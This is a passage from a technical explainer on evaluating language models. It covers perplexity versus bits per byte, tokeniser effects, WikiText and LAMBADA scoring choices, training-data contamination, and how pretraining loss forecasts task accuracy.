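| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |

Mixtral splits the text into almost 14% more pieces than Llama 3 does. Each piece is easier to predict, partly because the end of a word is often obvious from its beginning, so Mixtral's average per piece looks better than it should. Converting to a common unit raises Mixtral's perplexity by 22%.

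Researchers now usually avoid the problem by dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. The length of a text in bytes doesn't depend on the model, and neither does the meaning of its total probability. With logarithms to base 2, the total is in bits, and

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σᵢ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁) = (N/B) × log₂(perplexity),

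where B is the number of bytes and N is the number of tokens. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) derives the formula from the fact that the same total can be written as tokens times bits per token or as bytes times bits per byte.

Suppose two models give a 400-byte passage the same probability, equivalent to 320 bits. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 2^3.2, or 9.2, while the one that splits it into 80 has a perplexity of 2^4, or 16. Both score 0.8 bits per byte. If WikiText's test text is about 1.3 million bytes long, the largest Nvidia model's 584,600 natural units of information come to about 0.65 bits per byte.

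The evaluation program that Biderman and colleagues maintain reports bits per byte, perplexity per word and perplexity per byte. Perplexity per byte is 2 raised to the number of bits per byte, so 0.65 bits per byte gives a perplexity of 1.57 per byte. *zip2zip* (2025), which tests models whose vocabularies change as they process text, uses perplexity per byte for WikiText and three other collections.

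### What bits per byte leaves uncorrected

Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this isn't quite true. They consider untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Such a model has learned nothing, and its score is

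bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V.

If a model guesses blindly, doubling the vocabulary adds one bit per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects don't cancel out. The score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two tokenisers that both have a vocabulary of 200,000 differ by 0.88 bits per byte on English. These differences arise because tokenisers also learn from data. They turn common strings of letters into single tokens, so even blind guessing gives common text a higher probability than gibberish.

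The paper also proves that no score can have all three of these properties: only the true probabilities get the best score, models that make the same predictions get the same score, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two. This seems the right choice for comparing two finished models, because the tokeniser is part of each model and the advantage it gives is real. That advantage is a problem for someone who wants to know which network learned more from training. It probably shrinks as the network learns word frequencies during training, but the calculation for untrained models does not show by how much.

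Another proposed remedy compares a model with a baseline that predicts each of the model's tokens only from how often it occurs. Its supporters reported that across 56 training runs this score had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that the runs included models of very different sizes, and that larger models do better on both scores. After they removed the effect of size, the correlation was 0.057. Bits per character was always best with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the baseline comparison was best with a vocabulary somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

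Bits per byte is also unsuitable for comparing results across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested 50 small GPT-2 models, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, on texts with the same meaning in each language. Rankings by bits per byte mostly followed how many bytes each language needs. Chinese, which needs few, always came last. Rankings by perplexity mostly followed vocabulary size, with the smallest vocabularies ranked first. The paper recommends comparing the total bits for a whole sentence or document, without dividing by anything, provided that the texts are translations of each other. Dividing by bytes does not cause this problem for English models tested on the same English text, such as WikiText, because B is the same for all of them.

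### Formatting marks and reading windows

WikiText was prepared for older models that worked with whole words, so its punctuation is surrounded by spaces and the number 8,600 appears as "8 @,@ 600". Such text is rare on the web, and a generator trained on web pages scores worse because it predicts the odd spacing poorly. Radford and colleagues therefore ran the test texts through detokenisers, programs that turn "8 @,@ 600" back into "8,600". Because these detokenisers are invertible, meaning that the original can be restored exactly, they could treat the model's probability for the detokenised text as the probability of the original and still divide by the original number of tokens. This improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points without any change to the model. Shoeybi and colleagues used the same method.

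A detokeniser can't bring back the rare words that the marker has replaced. The marker occurred only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text. If it is as common in WikiText-2's test articles as in the rest of the collection, it occurs there more than 6,000 times. How much this affects the scores is unclear. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, but the smallest GPT-2 did better on WikiText-2, where the marker is more common, with a perplexity of 29.4 compared with 37.5 on WikiText-103. The largest did slightly worse on WikiText-2, with 18.3 compared with 17.5. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

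Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-2's limit is 1,024 tokens, so a program has to divide WikiText's test text into parts. The quickest method is to cut it into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, but then the model has to predict the start of each block without the preceding text. A sliding window reduces this problem. The program moves the window forward by a short step and scores only the new tokens, using the rest as context.

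In a guide, Hugging Face measured the perplexity of GPT-2 large (762 million parameters) on WikiText-2. It was 19.44 when the text was split into separate blocks, and 16.44 with a window that moved 512 tokens at a time, so that the model had at least 512 earlier tokens as context for every prediction after the first block. Hugging Face notes that 19.44 is close to the 19.93 that Radford and colleagues published for this model. This is mostly a coincidence, because 19.44 is per subword token and 19.93 is per original token. If GPT-2 splits this text as finely as the Nvidia team's text, 19.44 corresponds to about 26 per original token. Hugging Face also used text that had not been through a detokeniser, which probably explains some of the gap between 26 and 19.93.

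Shoeybi and colleagues moved their window only 32 tokens at a time, so after the first block, every prediction was based on at least 992 earlier tokens. This takes about 8,450 windows, compared with 264 for separate blocks. Biderman and colleagues' program uses separate blocks to save computing time, so its scores for the same model would be somewhat worse.

The choice of method matters less for models that can read more at once, because fewer tokens are then near the start of a block. WikiText's test articles average about 4,100 words and punctuation marks, and many current models can read that much at once. But a longer window gives the model more context, which can improve its score even if it is no better at using that context. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) reports that scores appear to improve as the test text gets longer, and that sliding windows make models look better on short inputs.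 A published perplexity is therefore hard to interpret without the unit, the window length and the step.

### GPT-2's results without further training

Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on several collections of text, without training the models on any of them. Most of the earlier systems in the table had trained on the collection they were tested on. Lower scores are better except on the Children's Book Test, where a model chooses which of ten words fills a gap.

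| Test | Best earlier result | 117 million parameters | 345 million | 762 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |
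| enwik8, bits per byte | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| text8, bits per character | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns, % correct | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| Children's Book Test, names, % correct | 82.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.05 |

The largest GPT-2 model beat the best earlier result on every test in the table except the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was almost twice as high. The team thinks this is probably because the benchmark has by far the most training text, which the earlier systems had been trained on, and because its sentences are shuffled, which removes all connections between one sentence and the next. GPT-2 had been trained on whole web pages, but on this benchmark it couldn't use earlier sentences to help predict the next one.

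The amount of training text the earlier systems had probably explains much of the pattern in the other rows as well. GPT-2 beat them easily on WikiText-2, where they had two million training tokens, but only narrowly on WikiText-103, where they had 103 million. The test articles are the same, yet the best earlier result was 39.14 with the small collection and 18.3 with the large one. GPT-2's large lead on WikiText-2 therefore reflects the shortage of training text there as much as GPT-2's own ability. The result was still remarkable, since GPT-2 had not trained on either collection.

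The team also gave GPT-2 tasks as prompts, and the results were much weaker. On CoQA, the set of conversations about a passage, its F1 was 55, while people score 89. It often answered "who" questions with any name from the passage. To get summaries of news articles, the team added "TL;DR:" after each article and kept the first three sentences that GPT-2 wrote. By the usual measure of word overlap, these were barely better than three random sentences from the article. The model answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. A model could therefore be the best at predicting text in 2019 and still be of little use for the tasks people now give such models.

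### Two models of the same size

Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia trained several models in the style of GPT-2. The smallest has 355 million parameters, and the second-smallest GPT-2 has 345 million. Both have 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. On WikiText-103, the Nvidia model has a perplexity of 19.31, and this GPT-2 has 26.37. The Nvidia model's perplexity is even close to that of the largest GPT-2, which has more than four times as many parameters.

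The Nvidia team's result does not show that they had found a better way to build a model, because their training text differed from GPT-2's. Radford and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia page from GPT-2's training text so that overlaps with test sets would not complicate their analysis. The Nvidia team included Wikipedia and removed only the articles in WikiText's test set, so their model had read many articles in the same style, with the same section headings and often about related subjects. It also had 174 gigabytes of training text, compared with 40 for GPT-2.

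The scoring may have differed too. The Nvidia team used overlapping windows with a very short step, while the GPT-2 paper doesn't describe its windows. In Hugging Face's example, the choice of window alone changed the result by three points. All these causes probably contribute to the seven-point gap, but the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

Comparisons within the Nvidia study are much more reliable because its three models share the same training text and scoring method. Their perplexities on WikiText-103 were 19.31 with 355 million parameters, 12.76 with 2.5 billion and 10.81 with 8.3 billion. The best earlier result was 15.79. This is good evidence that larger models of this kind predict Wikipedia better, as the team wanted to show.

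### Test articles in the training text

A model that has memorised a test article can predict it almost perfectly, and because the test set has only 60 articles, memorising a few is enough to distort the score. If a model has a perplexity of 20 on every article and then memorises one of average length, its overall perplexity falls to 20^(59/60), or about 19. If it memorises six such articles, its perplexity falls to 14.8.

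To look for such overlaps, Radford and colleagues counted how many of the eight-word sequences in each test set also occurred in GPT-2's training text, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They then made the same count against each test's own training text.

| Test set | Also in GPT-2's training text | Also in the test's own training text |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
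| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| One Billion Word | 3.75% | 13.19% |

WikiText-103's test set overlaps more with its own training articles than with GPT-2's web pages. One test article is also in the training set, and editors had reused paragraphs in several articles on similar subjects, such as battles of the Korean War. Models trained on WikiText-103 in the ordinary way therefore had a small unfair advantage over GPT-2. GPT-2's training text included one of the Children's Book Test's test books, *The Jungle Book*, so the GPT-2 team reported results on the validation set instead.

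Shoeybi and colleagues found an overlap of at most 10.8% between WikiText-103's test set and their own training text. Since this is close to the 9.09% overlap within WikiText-103 itself, they were confident that their training text included no test articles. The comparison is reassuring but not proof, because some of the 10.8% could come from copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites, which removing the originals would not catch. The count also misses passages that have been slightly reworded.

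The risk is greater for newer models. WikiText has been public since 2016, and developers who train on Wikipedia have to remove the test articles deliberately. Taylor and McCoy report a WikiText-2 perplexity of 2.82 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 6.40 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Larger models predict text better but also memorise more of it, and the scores do not separate the two effects. Taylor and McCoy also warn that people can game a test based on public data.

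### Hidden probabilities and chat models

When a company doesn't release its model's token probabilities, researchers can still run a GLUE task by scoring the model's written answers, but they can't calculate perplexity. A list of the few most probable tokens isn't enough, because the article's actual next token is often not on it. Outside researchers can therefore use WikiText to compare models with public weights, but for most of the leading commercial models they depend on what the developer publishes.

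*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions using people's preferences, and found that the trained versions put nearly all of their probability on a single next token. This can help an assistant write a coherent answer, but it makes the model worse at predicting someone else's text.

For example, suppose that in a certain context writers choose the word "large" 60% of the time and "big" 40% of the time. A base model that gives the two words the same probabilities has a perplexity of about 2. A chat model that gives "large" 99% and "big" 1% has a perplexity of 6.3, because it gives a very low probability to a word that writers often choose. Both models give "large" the higher probability, and a reader might find the chat model's writing as good or better. A rise in perplexity after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model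 has become worse at language.

Biderman and colleagues consider probability-based tests particularly useful for base models and for small or weak ones, which may not be able to write a usable answer. Developers who are training a base model also have all its probabilities and know what is in its training text. The developers of OLMo 3, a recent open model, checked their training runs on a held-out set of 18,523 documents. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same set and scores it in bits per byte. The set includes text from WikiText-103, books, scientific papers, computer code and Reddit discussions.

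## Predicting the last word of a passage with LAMBADA

A WikiText score averages over every token of an article, including many that a model can predict from the two or three words before them. LAMBADA tests only the last word of each passage. People could guess that word after reading the whole passage, but not after reading the last sentence alone. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test to check whether language models can use information from earlier in a text.

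In one passage, Julia tells a man with a cigarette in his mouth that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to press the shutter. In the last sentence, he nods, throws the cigarette away and takes the "camera", which is the word to be predicted. From that sentence alone, he could be taking the money, the keys or the bus. The word "camera" does not occur earlier, so a reader has to work out from "focused" and "shutter" that Julia wants him to take a photograph.

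LAMBADA suits generative models for the same reason WikiText does, but its main score is accuracy, the share of passages for which the model's top prediction is the right word. Paperno and colleagues preferred accuracy to perplexity because people can name the exact word, so a good model should do more than give it a high probability.

### From novels to test passages

The passages come from the Book Corpus, a collection of unpublished novels. The team chose unpublished novels so that general knowledge would help less than it might with news or famous books. After removing duplicates and potentially offensive material, they had 5,325 novels. They used half as training text and took the test passages from the other half, so a model could not learn about a character from another chapter of the same book.

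Each passage consists of a final sentence and just enough complete sentences before it to reach 50 tokens. Passages average 75 tokens. Four simple language models first computed the probability of each passage's last word. If any of them gave it a probability of 0.00175 or more, about 1 in 570, the team dropped the passage, because the few words just before it were probably enough to guess it.

People then judged a random sample of the remaining passages. One person tried to guess the word from the whole passage, and about 85 of every 100 passages failed this step. A second person guessed wrong on another six or seven. Up to ten other people then saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The team dropped the passage if any of them found the word, which removed three to five more. About one passage in 25 survived, at an average cost of $1.24. This left 4,869 passages for development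 and 5,153 for testing.

Guesses had to match the author's word exactly, because deciding which other words fit would have been too expensive. A passage in which "sofa" and "couch" fit equally well could therefore get into the test if both readers happened to choose the author's word. For *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a new reader tried 100 of the development passages and got 86 right. Later papers use 86% as the human score, but a score from one reader on 100 passages is uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

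The automatic filter also makes the first results look worse. Of the five language models that Paperno and colleagues tested, none got more than 0.1% of the passages right, although three scored between 19% and 22% on a control set of unfiltered passages from the same novels. The team had removed the passages that similar models found easy, so, as they acknowledge, such models were bound to fail.

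### Copying and understanding

The selection favours target words that appear earlier in the passage. More than 80% of LAMBADA's targets do, compared with less than 15% before the human filtering. Names make up 48% of the targets, common nouns 37% and verbs 7.7%. A reader often cannot guess a character's name from the last sentence alone, but the rest of the passage usually contains only a few candidates. Many verbs, such as "ask" and "answer", are easy to guess from the last sentence, so few of them passed the filtering.

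One passage is a conversation about a craftsman. Gabriel speaks, then Heather, then Flannery, and the last sentence is another remark followed by "said" and the missing word, "Gabriel". A model could predict this word by learning that people in a dialogue take turns, even if it hadn't learned what "craftsman" means.

Chu and colleagues tested how well a model could do on LAMBADA by copying a word from the passage. They trained networks on 1.6 million passages whose last word also occurred earlier, and let them choose only among the words of the passage, much as a SQuAD head chooses a span. The best network scored 49.0%. Choosing the passage's most frequent word, excluding very common words like "the", scored only 11.7%, so copying well requires some skill in choosing the word. On the control set, however, the best network scored 9.3%, well below the 21.9% of an ordinary language model from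 the original paper, so doing well on LAMBADA had not made it good at predicting text in general.

Chu and colleagues also sorted the 100 passages by the kind of understanding each seemed to require. A passage could belong to more than one group.

| What the passage requires | Passages | Best network, % correct | Human reader, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a name is missing and only one is available | 9 | 89 | 100 |
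| Keeping track of who is speaking | 19 | 84 | 100 |
| Recognising a simple reference to something mentioned | 18 | 56 | 72 |
| Applying one rule about how stories or dialogues proceed | 16 | 50 | 88 |
| Linking events or turns in a conversation by meaning | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Working out what pronouns and similar words refer to | 21 | 38 | 90 |
| Knowing a particular fact about the world | 24 | 21 | 88 |

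The groups are small, so a single passage changes a group's percentage by four to eleven points. Even so, the network clearly came close to the human reader on passages where following names was enough, and fell far behind on passages that required more. A score of about 50% on LAMBADA is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

Higher scores are better evidence, because a system that can only copy cannot get above about 83%, the share of passages whose answer appears earlier in the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 86.4%, so even if it got all of those passages right, it must also have got about a fifth of the others right. The human reader got 7 of 13 right when the answer did not appear earlier. Copying can also require understanding, since choosing the right name or object from a passage may depend on following the story.

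### Five ways to change the score

A LAMBADA score can depend more on the rules for answering than on the model. *Universal Transformers* (2018) tested a new kind of network on LAMBADA both as a prediction task, where any word was allowed, and as a reading task, where the answer had to come from the passage. The network scored about 19% on the prediction task, according to Radford and colleagues, and 56.25% on the reading task, according to *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019).

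OpenAI's GPT-2 could answer with any word and scored 52.66%. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong predictions were sensible continuations that could not end a sentence. For example, one passage ends with the narrator saying that she doesn't care about "signs". A generator might well predict "the" or "his", because its input doesn't show that the sentence ends after one more word. The people who built the test knew that it does. The GPT-2 team therefore barred the model from answering with stop words, which are very common words like "the" and "of". This raised the score to 63.24% without any change to the model. It also made the comparison with people fairer, though the correction is rough because the filter still allows an adjective such as "small" that needs a noun after it. Restricting GPT-2 to words from the passage, as the best earlier system did, lowered its score, because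 19% of the answers do not appear there.

Many target words consist of several tokens, so Shoeybi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if their model predicted every token. They used teacher forcing, which means the program supplies the correct earlier tokens before checking the next one. This doesn't help the model, because one wrong token already makes the whole answer wrong.

The team calls their method equivalent to predicting the whole word, but it isn't always. Suppose a model gives "Gabriel" a probability of 30%, "Flannery" 25% and "Florence" 20%, and the last two names begin with the same token. That token then has a probability of 45%, so the model's first choice is wrong even though "Gabriel" is the most probable name. Such cases are probably uncommon.

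The text also comes in two versions. The original release is preprocessed, with lower-case letters and spaces around the punctuation. OpenAI and the Nvidia team used a raw version with ordinary capitals and spacing. Generators trained on ordinary text should score higher on the raw version, for the same reason that detokenisers help on WikiText. Capitals may matter even more here, because they show which words are names, and almost half the answers are names. Wizwand's *word prediction*, a web page that collects published results, lists the OpenAI and standard versions separately.

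Such details are easy to miss when repeating OpenAI's test. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a post on Hugging Face, a user ran the smallest GPT-2 through the evaluation program that Biderman and colleagues maintain. The model's accuracy was 32.6%, while OpenAI had reported 45.99%. The gap is about twenty times the standard error, so chance cannot explain it. Most of it probably comes from the stop-word filter, which raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy by 10.6 points. The perplexity was also worse, at 40.1 instead of 35.1, so something else must have differed too.

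GPT-3's developers showed the model that only one word was missing by giving it solved examples with a blank in place of the last word. In one example, Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend ____, and the answer given is "Bob". With several such examples, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with 76.2% with no examples and 77.8% with examples but no blanks. With only one example, it scored 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because the model needs several to recognise the pattern. The blanks also reduced the accuracy of the smallest version of GPT-3 by almost 20%.

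### Scores from 2016 to the latest results

The table shows how accuracy rose and how often the rules changed along the way.

| Year | System | How it answered | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of five language models | any word | 0.1 |
| 2016 | Random choice | a capitalised word from the passage | 7.3 |
| 2017 | Best network of Chu and colleagues | a word from the passage | 49.0 |
| 2018 | Best system before GPT-2 | a word from the passage | 59.2 |
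| 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | any word | 52.7 |
| 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | any word except stop words | 63.2 |
| 2019 | Nvidia's GPT-2-style model, 8.3 billion | every token of the word | 66.5 |
| 2020 | Microsoft's Turing-NLG, 17 billion | not stated in the GPT-3 paper | 68.0 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion | no solved examples | 76.2 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion | solved examples with blanks | 86.4 |

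Nvidia's gain over GPT-2 may be much larger than the three points that the reported scores suggest. Shoeybi and colleagues describe their scoring in detail but do not mention a stop-word filter. If they did not use one, their 66.5% should be compared with GPT-2's unfiltered 52.7%. The smaller models support this reading. Nvidia's 355-million-parameter model scored 45.2% on LAMBADA, ten points below a GPT-2 of almost the same size, although it predicted WikiText far better. If the filter added about ten points to GPT-2's score, that would explain most of the reversal. The two teams also trained on different text, so this explanation is not certain.

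LAMBADA scores have had little room to improve since GPT-3. Wizwand lists 87.15% for MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and 86.9% for PaLM 2-L, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 from 2023. Both are within a point of GPT-3's score and close to the human estimate. Changing the prompt can move a model's score by ten points, so a one-point difference is almost no evidence of which model is better. The remaining errors may also include many on passages where several words fit and the author chose a less obvious one.

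### Novels in the training text

The Book Corpus later became a common source of training text, so a generator may have memorised some of the test passages. Shoeybi and colleagues therefore excluded the collection (which they call BooksCorpus) from the training text for their GPT-2-style models. They kept it for their BERT-style models, which they did not test on LAMBADA. They also counted shared eight-word sequences, as they had for WikiText, and found an overlap of at most 1.4%.

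Radford and colleagues found that LAMBADA passages overlapped with GPT-2's training text by 1.2% on average. GPT-2 did better on passages with more than 15% overlap, where its perplexity was about two points lower, but only about 1 passage in 200 had a significant overlap. When the team excluded every passage with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so copying from the training text cannot explain GPT-2's result.

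Overlap was a more serious problem for GPT-3, because a bug stopped its developers from removing test material from long training documents such as books. About 43% of LAMBADA's test passages shared at least one sequence of words with the training text. This figure is not comparable with GPT-2's 1.2%, which is the share of sequences that matched. GPT-3 scored 86.9% on the passages with a match and 86.0% on the others. The similarity is reassuring, although the passages without a match might happen to be easier. The blanks in the prompt may also have made it harder for the model to continue a memorised sentence word for word.

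These checks apply only to the models tested. The effect could be larger for a model trained on more books, or on the same books repeated several times.

### LAMBADA in architecture research

Researchers who design new kinds of network still use LAMBADA in 2026, mostly on models far smaller than GPT-3. Many are looking for replacements for attention that need less computation, since the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. They typically train several designs on the same text and compare the results.

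LAMBADA often appears twice in these comparisons. *LoGo* (2026) and *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) report its perplexity next to WikiText's and its accuracy next to the scores on multiple-choice tests. *KDA+* (2026) and *Dynamic Linear Attention* (2026) classify it as a test of commonsense reasoning, and *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) classifies even WikiText that way. The label fits only part of LAMBADA, because about a quarter of the passages in the sample that Chu and colleagues sorted required a particular fact about the world, while many others mainly required keeping track of names and speakers.

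*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the versions without ordinary attention. KronLSTM is the team's own design.

| Design | LAMBADA accuracy, % | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| KronLSTM | 47.97 | 11.72 |
| KDA | 47.35 | 12.67 |
| GDN | 46.94 | 12.58 |
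| GDN-2 | 46.92 | 12.54 |
| Mamba-3 | 45.64 | 12.95 |
| mLSTM | 44.38 | 13.87 |

None of these models is close to a perfect score, so LAMBADA can still distinguish between them, but only when the differences are large. With 5,153 passages, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 points. KronLSTM's lead over KDA is 0.6 points, or 32 passages, and could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 3.6-point gap between KronLSTM and mLSTM. By perplexity, KronLSTM has a clearer lead, and KDA drops from second place to fourth.

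The choice of training text can affect LAMBADA scores more than the model's design. Hartl and colleagues also trained versions of KronLSTM and GDN-2 that spent the last quarter of their training on long documents. With the same total number of tokens, perplexity on LAMBADA fell by about four points for both, to 7.66 and 8.36, which is several times the difference between the two designs. This may be because the long documents contained more writing that resembles novels. Practice with long inputs is an unlikely reason, since a LAMBADA passage has only about 75 tokens.

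Training text probably also explains why these models do worse than the 2019 GPT-2 of about the same size, which scored 52.7% even without the stop-word filter. Hartl and colleagues used web pages selected for their educational value, which presumably include little fiction. LAMBADA is therefore much more useful for comparing designs trained on identical text than for comparing models from different developers.

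Even when models are trained on the same text, the design with the best perplexity on LAMBADA may not be the best overall. *Tapered Language Models* (2026) gives a network's early layers more parameters than its late ones. In eight comparisons with ordinary networks, this improved LAMBADA perplexity and average accuracy on eight commonsense tests every time, and WikiText perplexity seven times. In *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026), the new design also had the lowest perplexity on both LAMBADA and WikiText. But its average accuracy on six tasks, including LAMBADA, was 41.5%, slightly below the 42.2% of an older design with the same number of layers.

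## How well prediction scores forecast other abilities

Developers track a model's loss on held-out text (the logarithm of its perplexity) throughout pretraining and use it to choose between designs, settings and training data. They therefore need to know how often the model with the lowest loss does worse than a competing model on other tasks.

Among models of very different quality, prediction scores correlate closely with task scores. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models with between 1.3 billion and 72 billion parameters. They measured bits per character on about 100 million characters each of recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using the same 1,900-token window for every model. They then averaged each model's scores on twelve tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation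 between bits per character and average test score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area (negative because fewer bits mean better prediction).

A straight line fitted to the overall results had a typical error of 3.1 points, which is small compared with the range from the weakest model to the strongest but large compared with the gap between models with similar scores. If the line predicts that one model will beat another by 3 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, that model will score higher about three times in four.

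The text used to measure prediction also has to suit the task. Prediction scores on web pages forecast mathematics scores much less well than those on mathematics papers did, and prediction scores on code forecast general knowledge poorly. For MMLU, which draws on examinations and textbooks, the correlation was −0.89 with prediction scores on web pages and −0.93 with those on textbooks.

Some models did better on the tests than their predictions of text suggested. Alibaba's Qwen models did so by a wide margin in mathematics, and they gave suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words of two mathematics tests. Huang and colleagues concluded that Qwen's training data may have included test material, and left these models out of the mathematics correlation. Held-out text has a practical advantage here, because researchers can collect new text every month but need much longer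 to write a new test.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that training data largely determines how a given loss translates into task results, while model size, tokeniser and even major differences in architecture matter little. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that models' average accuracy on five tests, including LAMBADA and SQuAD, followed a single curve when plotted against bits per byte on held-out text. The models had 14 to 600 million parameters and were trained on their text once, repeatedly, or with paraphrases added. Loss is therefore more useful for comparing two designs trained on the same data than for comparing two sets of training data.

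### Steady loss and sudden gains in accuracy

Loss can fall steadily while accuracy on a task stays at the level of guessing. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 6%. If training raises the right option to 2% and then 5% while the wrong one stays at 6%, the loss falls each time, but the model still gets the question wrong. A further small rise to 7% makes its answer right. If many questions reach this point together, accuracy rises abruptly.

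The effect is stronger when an answer has several tokens and all of them must be right. The table assumes a ten-token answer and a model that picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

If this were the whole explanation, the jump would disappear with a score that gives credit for partial progress. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks it doesn't. Models of all sizes stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss L fell below a threshold η, and then improved:

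performance above guessing = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f(L) grows as the loss falls. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, among the tasks with such a threshold. A straight line cannot describe models on both sides of it, and Huang and colleagues limit their own conclusion to well-trained models.

Forecasts for single tasks often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

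### Choosing training data with small models

Few developers can afford to train several large models to find the best training data, so they train small ones and assume that the datasets would rank the same way with large models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the study checked whether the dataset that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Comparing models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset for about 80% of pairs, with roughly 2% of the compute needed to train the billion-parameter models. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of compute.

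These choices relied on the small models' test results, not on their loss on ordinary text. But small models often do no better than chance on a test, so the team also tried scoring them by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, which treats the answer as a very short piece of held-out text. This worked as well as accuracy or better for small models. On two sets of programming problems, it raised the share of these choices that were correct from about chance to 80%.

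Adding up the probabilities of all the options, including the wrong ones, worked about as well, so the method may not depend on the small models knowing the answers. A high total may mean that the training data contained a lot of text on the subject, which would also help a larger model.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a test reliable for such decisions. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few saved versions of a training run, divided by that model's average. If models score between 30% and 40%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20. Across tests, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of correct decisions, while neither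 signal nor noise alone predicted that share well.

The team then replaced each test's usual score with bits per byte of the correct answer. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio for models with a billion parameters, and the share of dataset pairs that models with 150 million parameters ranked correctly.

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Right order, usual score (%) | Right order, bits per byte (%) |
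|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest ending | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| TriviaQA: answer factual questions | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 85.3 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| ARC Easy: school science | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MBPP: write short programs | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH: harder mathematics | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
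| Average of all 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The gains in mathematics are of limited use because they are in predicting answer probabilities rather than accuracy. The paper uses the same kind of score for small and large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that small models' answer probabilities predict large models' answer probabilities. When Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict large models' accuracy in mathematics, their results were close to chance whichever small-model score they used.

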